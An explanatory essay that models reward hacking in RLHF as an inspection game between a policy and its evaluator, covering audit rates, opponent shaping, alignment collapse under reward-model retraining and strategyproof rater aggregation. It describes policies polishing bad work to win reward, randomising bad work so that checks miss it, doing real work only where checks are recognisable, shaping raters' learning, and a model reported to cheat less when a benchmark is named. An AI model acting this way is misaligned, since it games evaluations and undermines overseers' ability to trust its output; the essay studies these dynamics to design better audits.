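When developers catch a model cheating and start to penalise it, they are changing how they judge in response to the policy. The best choice for the policy and for the evaluator then depends on what the other does next, so the problem no longer reduces to a single player. The simplest model is an *inspection game*, in which one player can cheat and the other can spend resources to check.

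### An inspection game

The following game is an illustration with invented numbers. For each task, the policy either does real work or polishes bad work until it looks good. The evaluator either skims the result and accepts it, or runs a check that always exposes bad work. The policy gets 0.7 for real work whether or not the evaluator checks it. This reward is no higher because an honest answer looks less impressive than a polished one. The evaluator loses 0.2 by running a check and 1 by accepting bad work.

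| | Evaluator skims | Evaluator checks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy does real work | Policy earns 0.7, evaluator loses 0 | Policy earns 0.7, evaluator loses 0.2 |
| Policy polishes bad work | Policy earns 1, evaluator loses 1 | Policy earns 0, evaluator loses 0.2 |

Suppose the evaluator always checks 10% of the work. Polished bad work then earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 on average, more than the 0.7 that real work earns, so the policy never does real work. The evaluator loses 0.2 on each task it checks and 1 on each task it skims and accepts, so for as long as it keeps this rule it loses an average of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.92 per task.

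An evaluator that adapts would start checking everything. The policy would switch to real work, the checks would become a waste of money, the evaluator would drop them, and the policy would go back to polishing. The only stable outcome is for each player to choose at random, at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. If the evaluator checks a share c of the work, polishing earns 1 − c, which equals the 0.7 that real work earns when c is 0.3. If a share b of the work is bad, skimming costs the evaluator b on average, which equals the price of a check when b is 0.2. So the evaluator checks 30% of the work, and 20% is bad. The evaluator loses 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 on checks and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 on the bad work it accepts, or 0.2 in total.

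Players who learn by trial and error may never settle at these rates. Bad work becomes more common whenever the evaluator checks less than 30% of the work, and checks become more common whenever more than 20% of the work is bad, so the two rates keep cycling. Garrido-Merchán works through a game with the same kind of cycle, in which two simple learners move further from the equilibrium, from a distance of 0.707 to 0.907 in fifty steps.

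### The value of commitment

The evaluator can do better than this by committing in advance to a checking rate slightly above 30%. At 31%, polishing earns 0.69, so real work is the policy's best response. The evaluator then accepts no bad work and loses only 0.31 × 0.2 = 0.062 from checking. This loss approaches 0.06 as the rate falls towards 30%. Compared with the outcome in which both players adapt, commitment avoids the 0.14 loss from bad work.

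The evaluator's commitment to checking is hard to keep. Once the policy does only real work, checks find nothing, and the evaluator could save 0.06 per task by stopping. A policy that adjusted to this temptation would start polishing again. Developers can remove the temptation by writing the checking rate into the training code. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, a 2026 study of a game between a model that solves tasks and a model that audits it, mentions another solution, from economics. An employer who can't commit to inspections may delegate them to a supervisor who is paid separately, at the risk that the supervisor colludes with the worker.

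When both players adapt, a harsher penalty reduces checking but not bad work. Suppose a policy caught polishing loses 1 instead of earning nothing. Polishing then earns 1 − 2c, which equals 0.7 when c is 0.15. The evaluator halves its checks, but 20% of the work is still bad, because that share depends only on the evaluator's own costs. Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties, and it also appears in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. Lowering the cost of a check to 0.1 does reduce the share of bad work, to 10%. An evaluator that commits to a checking rate also benefits from the harsher penalty, because it can deter polishing by checking just over 15% of the work, at a cost of about 0.03.

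### Checks during training

Experiments with language models suggest that a very rare check with an enormous penalty deters polishing less than a common check with a mild one, although by this arithmetic the two would work equally well. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) added audits by a more trusted reward model to the training. A separate judge preferred the policy's answers about 4 percentage points more often for each tenfold increase in audit frequency. Auditing 2% of answers with a severe penalty gave a win rate of 67.2%, compared with 66.6% for no audits, although a second measure, the study's "capture index", fell by half. A plausible reason for the weak effect is that a policy learns only from answers it has tried, so a penalty it hardly ever incurs gives it little to learn from.

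The effect of a check also depends on the reward given to a caught hack. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), policies learned to pass weak tests on programming problems, and the researchers could send only some of the passing programs to a strict verifier. The training algorithm compares the rewards of a group of answers to the same problem. If every answer in the group is a hack and the verifier resets them all to the reward for failure, the rewards are still equal, so the policy gets no training signal. The researchers therefore set the reward for a caught hack as far below the reward for failure as the reward for a pass is above it. With this correction, auditing the groups with the fewest passes cut hacking to almost nothing within about ten steps, while auditing groups in random order left it at 36 to 52%.

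In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, by contrast, random audits were about as efficient as targeted ones, so the advantage of targeting may depend on the task. An evaluator also doesn't have to check every answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a small model to replace digits according to rules, with a verifier that rewarded correct answers and hacks equally. Ordinary training raised the reward but lowered correctness. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers was enough to raise correctness and reduce hacks.

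### What each evaluator demands of the policy

The policy can beat the evaluator who checks 10% of the work with a habit, stored in its weights, of polishing everything. This habit can keep working after training ends.

When the evaluator adapts, polishing stops being worthwhile once the evaluator checks more than 30% of the work. Polishing earns a reward of 0.9 when the evaluator checks 10% of the work but only 0.6 when it checks 40%, so the policy has to adjust to the evaluator's current strategy. With frozen weights, it can do this only if the prompt or conversation contains clues about that strategy. Otherwise, it needs further training after each change.

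The policy's bad work also has to be unpredictable. Suppose the policy does bad work on 20% of tasks, always the last in each batch of five. An evaluator that notices the pattern checks only those tasks and loses 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 on average. The policy earns 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, less than the 0.7 it could have earned by doing honest work on every task. A policy with frozen weights can avoid such patterns because its word choices are partly random.

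It is just as important that the policy can't predict which work the evaluator will check. If it can tell which 31% will be checked, it can do real work there and polish the rest. It then earns 0.31 × 0.7 + 0.69 × 1 = 0.907, and the evaluator loses 0.31 × 0.2 + 0.69 × 1 = 0.752, even though the evaluator checks exactly as often as it committed to. Frequent checks give little protection if the model can recognise them. This matters in practice, since Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when its prompt mentioned a benchmark.

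### Influencing what the opponent learns

An opponent who learns also offers an opportunity that a fixed evaluator doesn't, because the policy's behaviour now affects how the opponent will play later. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, developed the best-known method for exploiting this, now called *opponent shaping*. An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy as if the other player's strategy were fixed. Their learner instead maximises its payoff after the opponent's next learning step. If V₁ and V₂ are the two players' payoffs, θ₁ and θ₂ are their strategies, and η is the size of the opponent's step, the first player moves in the direction

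∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the second, the mixed derivative measures how a change in the first player's strategy alters what the opponent learns, and ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how the resulting change in the opponent's strategy affects the first player's payoff.

In the inspection game, the ordinary term for the share of bad work b is 0.3 − c, where c is the evaluator's rate of checks. More bad work also teaches the evaluator to check more, which lowers the policy's reward, so the shaping term subtracts ηb. The rate of checks stops changing only when b is 0.2, and b stops changing when c is 0.3 − 0.2η. If η is 0.5, the evaluator checks 20% of the work instead of 30%. The policy still does bad work 20% of the time, but its average reward rises from 0.7 to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.72 because it holds back when bad work would make the evaluator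 check more.

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) distinguishes shaping an opponent's learning from anticipating the opponent. A policy that anticipates more checks does more real work to prepare for them, while a policy that shapes the evaluator's learning does more real work so that the evaluator won't learn to check more.

Shaping can benefit both players. Foerster and colleagues tested it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. Two ordinary learners mostly learned to defect, and each lost an average of 1.98 per round. Two shaping learners lost only 1.06 each, usually by cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. When a shaping learner played an ordinary one, the shaper lost 1.28 per round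 and the ordinary learner lost 1.54, so both did better than two ordinary learners, but the shaper gained more.

This method of shaping an opponent's learning needs a good model of the opponent. It was tested in a game about collecting coins, where taking a coin of the other player's colour hurts that player. About 80% of the coins that learners using the method collected were their own colour when they had access to each other's parameters, compared with about 60% when they had to infer the parameters from behaviour. A policy trying to shape its raters would know far less about how they learn. Ordinary reinforcement learning also lacks the shaping term, which Foerster and colleagues had to add deliberately.

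### Who moves first in RLHF

When an evaluator commits to a rate of checks and a policy responds, they are playing a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader chooses a strategy first and a follower plays the best response to it. Several researchers describe RLHF as such a game, but they disagree about which player leads.

For Garrido-Merchán, the leader is the designer who chooses the reward model and the strength of the KL penalty, and the follower is the algorithm that trains the policy. Reward hacking is then the follower's correct response to a badly chosen commitment.

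Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, use the same order of moves to ask which reward the leader should choose, and conclude that it should exaggerate the user's preferences. Suppose a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the designer uses these values as rewards, with β at 1, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to its original behavior, and the share of neutral answers rises only to 23%. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise that share to 69%, and the average value to the user increases from 1.23 to 1.69.

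If rewards must lie between 0 and some maximum, the best choice is provably to give the maximum to every answer above a certain value and nothing to every answer below it. The cut-off equals the average value that the trained policy delivers, which is 1.69 in the example. The limit on rewards keeps the policy from moving too far from its starting point.

This advice depends on how well the designer knows what users value. In the reading test, the reward model scored the wrong answer with quotations at 1.5 and the right answer at 0.5, and the starting policy gave the wrong answer 10% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. With β at 1, training on these scores makes the wrong answer 0.68 times as common as the right one. If the designer treats the scores as the user's true values and exaggerates them to 3 and 0, the wrong answer becomes five times as common as the right one.

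Other formulations make the policy the leader. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes two such methods, STA-RLHF and SPAC, in which the reward model responds to the policy. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) also has a leader and a follower, but both are policies. The leader writes an answer, and the follower sees it and tries to write a better one.

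Who moves first depends on how often developers retrain the reward model. If they fit it once and then train the policy against it to the end, the designer moves first. If they retrain it almost completely after each small change in the policy, the policy moves first and the reward model responds. Moving first is an advantage only if the leader takes the response into account, and in ordinary RLHF neither leader does. Designers usually pass on the fitted scores unaltered, and the training algorithm treats the current reward model as permanent.

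### Collapse under retraining

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, examine what goes wrong when a policy that should act as a leader ignores its influence. Let θ be the policy's parameters, φ the reward model's parameters and φ*(θ) the parameters that retraining reaches on the policy's own answers. J is the average reward minus the KL penalty. The full effect of a change in the policy is

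∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ).

The first term is the ordinary one, which favours answers that score well with the current reward model. The second, the *steering term*, accounts for how current answers change the next reward model's scoring by becoming training data for it.

Gauthier and colleagues argue that a policy which followed both terms would correct itself. In a simplified version of their analysis, where people label single answers with a number, the steering term adds approximately

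−(r − U) × g²

to the reward of an answer. Here r is the answer's current score, U is its true quality and g measures how strongly the score responds to changes in the reward model. If an answer is worth less than its score, the policy expects its label to bring the score down and has less reason to give it. If the answer is worth more than its score, the policy has more reason to give it.

An ordinary policy does not account for this and moves towards whatever the reward model currently overrates. In the paper's informal account, the labels may then correct the error, but by that time the policy has moved to another region where the reward model has had little data. The paper calls this failure *alignment collapse*, and elsewhere describes it more strongly as retraining that reinforces the errors the policy exploits. Retraining on accurate labels can do this when the reward model is too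 simple to fit the truth, so that correcting one error creates another. If the labels are inaccurate, it can happen even when the reward model is able to fit the truth.

The proposed remedy, *foresighted policy optimization*, adds an approximate steering term to the reward. One version uses the true quality U, which developers don't normally have. The other compares the scores that two successive reward models give to an answer. If the newer model's score is lower, the answer was probably overrated, and the policy gets less reward for it.

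In a simulation with ten-dimensional "answers" and a small neural network as the reward model, ordinary training first improved the policy and then drove it away from the best answer. The version with access to true quality reached the best answer. Two simpler changes, using a larger reward model and keeping all the earlier training data, each largely prevented the decline. Keeping a moderately larger store of recent data did not reliably prevent it.

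The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B and a reward model in which only the final layer changed. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight short answers to a prompt, and the researchers trained it towards the highest-scoring one, with or without the correction. Another language model then compared how the trained policies answered 817 questions designed to invite common falsehoods.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
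|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with true quality, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Correction without it, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |

The second result is more relevant to developers, but it is weak. The one-sided p-value is 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each figure also comes from a single training run. Because the researchers compared the trained policies only with one another, the results don't show that ordinary training made the model worse than it was at the start. Some of the stronger correction's wins may reflect caution, since the judge was instructed to penalize confident errors. For example, when asked to name the Gulf state that begins with "United", the policy trained with that correction replied that it had no information.

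Other work finds that retraining usually helps. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training, each with new comparisons and a new reward model. A much larger model stood in for human judgment, and the gap between its scores and the reward model's shrank from round to round. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

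The best results came from combining the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from its supervised fine-tuned version each time. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. The benefit of combining rounds agrees with Gauthier and colleagues' finding about keeping old data. Retraining doesn't inevitably lead to collapse, and developers can reduce the danger with ordinary precautions before they try to make the policy far-sighted.

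### If the labels are wrong too

The argument that a far-sighted policy corrects itself depends on new labels reflecting true quality. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on a language model, "true quality" was how predictable the answer's wording was to a frozen copy of the starting model. Wolf and colleagues also used a model to label the answers. Neither study included people whom the policy might mislead.

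Suppose raters supply the labels, and retraining makes the reward model's average score on the policy's answers equal to the average label. A far-sighted policy can then raise its long-run score only by raising the average label. That requires better answers if the labels record quality, but if they record approval, it only requires more approval, whether or not the answers are right. Polishing wrong answers to win approval would then bring a lasting gain, because retraining on the raters' labels would not remove it.

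The steering term can change sign. Suppose raters approve a polished wrong answer 65% of the time and the current reward model scores it at 0.5. Its true quality is 0, so with accurate labels r − U is 0.5 and the correction counts against the answer. With the raters' labels, the difference is 0.5 − 0.65 = −0.15, and the correction counts in its favour. A far-sighted policy would therefore favour answers that people overrate but the reward model has not yet learned to overrate, as well as those the reward model already overrates, which an ordinary policy exploits too. The version of the remedy without access to true quality has the same problem, because the raters' approval would raise the answer's score from one reward model to the next.

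Foresight would still protect against errors that only the reward model makes, such as giving a meaningless string a high score, but not against errors the reward model shares with its raters. The simpler precautions have the same limit, because a larger reward model with a longer memory fits all its labels more accurately, including those that are wrong in the same way every time.

Raters who knew the policy's habits and updated their beliefs correctly would not stay misled on average, but raters seldom learn which of their verdicts were wrong, though developers could tell them. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* cites a result by the economist Rahman that occasional staged violations can keep a monitor honest when monitoring takes effort. In RLHF, developers could similarly mix in answers with known errors, measure how many the raters accept, and adjust the raters' instructions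 or the weight of their labels. This is also an inspection game, in which the rater is the player being inspected, and the planted errors have to resemble the ones the current policy makes.

### Raters who misreport

Raters can also give wrong labels on purpose. A person who wants a model to favour certain political views can gain by exaggerating in every comparison. Suppose three raters want answers of 100, 120 and 300 words, and developers aim for the average of what the raters report. If all three are honest, the target is about 173 words. The third rater can move it to 300 by reporting 680.

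In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this problem for raters who care about the final policy and can answer as if they had other preferences. They show that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not *strategyproof*. A method is strategyproof if each rater does best by answering truthfully, whatever the others report. With one of the two methods, a single strategic rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case by overstating a preference about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

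Fully preventing raters from gaining by misreporting their preferences can greatly reduce the average benefit to them. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any such strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best policy's average benefit. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, which says that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Suppose a method always follows the first of ten raters. That rater values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The method chooses A, with an average value of 0.1, although B has an average value of 0.999. More data would not help, because the method would choose A even with complete information about everyone's preferences.

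They therefore settle for an approximately strategyproof method. It estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature of an answer, takes the median across raters, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat too favourable. In the example with three raters, the median length is 120 words, and the third rater can't raise it by exaggerating.

This requires further assumptions. Each rater's preferences must be a weighted sum of known features, the policy must be able to vary the average level of each feature independently, and each rater must have compared a wide enough range of answers. With d features, k raters and n comparisons per rater, a rater's possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). The bound on how far the policy falls short of the best one has two parts, which grow roughly with √(d/k) and k√(d/n). The first is small only when there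 are many more raters than features. Because of the second, developers who double the number of raters need four times as many comparisons from each to keep the same guarantee.

A strategyproof method gives raters no reason to misreport their preferences, but it doesn't correct a rater who honestly trusts a misleading quotation. The median can make this kind of error harder to correct. Suppose six of ten raters give quotations a weight of 1 because they never look them up, while the four who do look them up give a weight of −2. The average weight is −0.2, so a policy trained on it would learn to avoid quotations. The median weight is 1, and the four careful raters can't change it by giving quotations an even lower weight.
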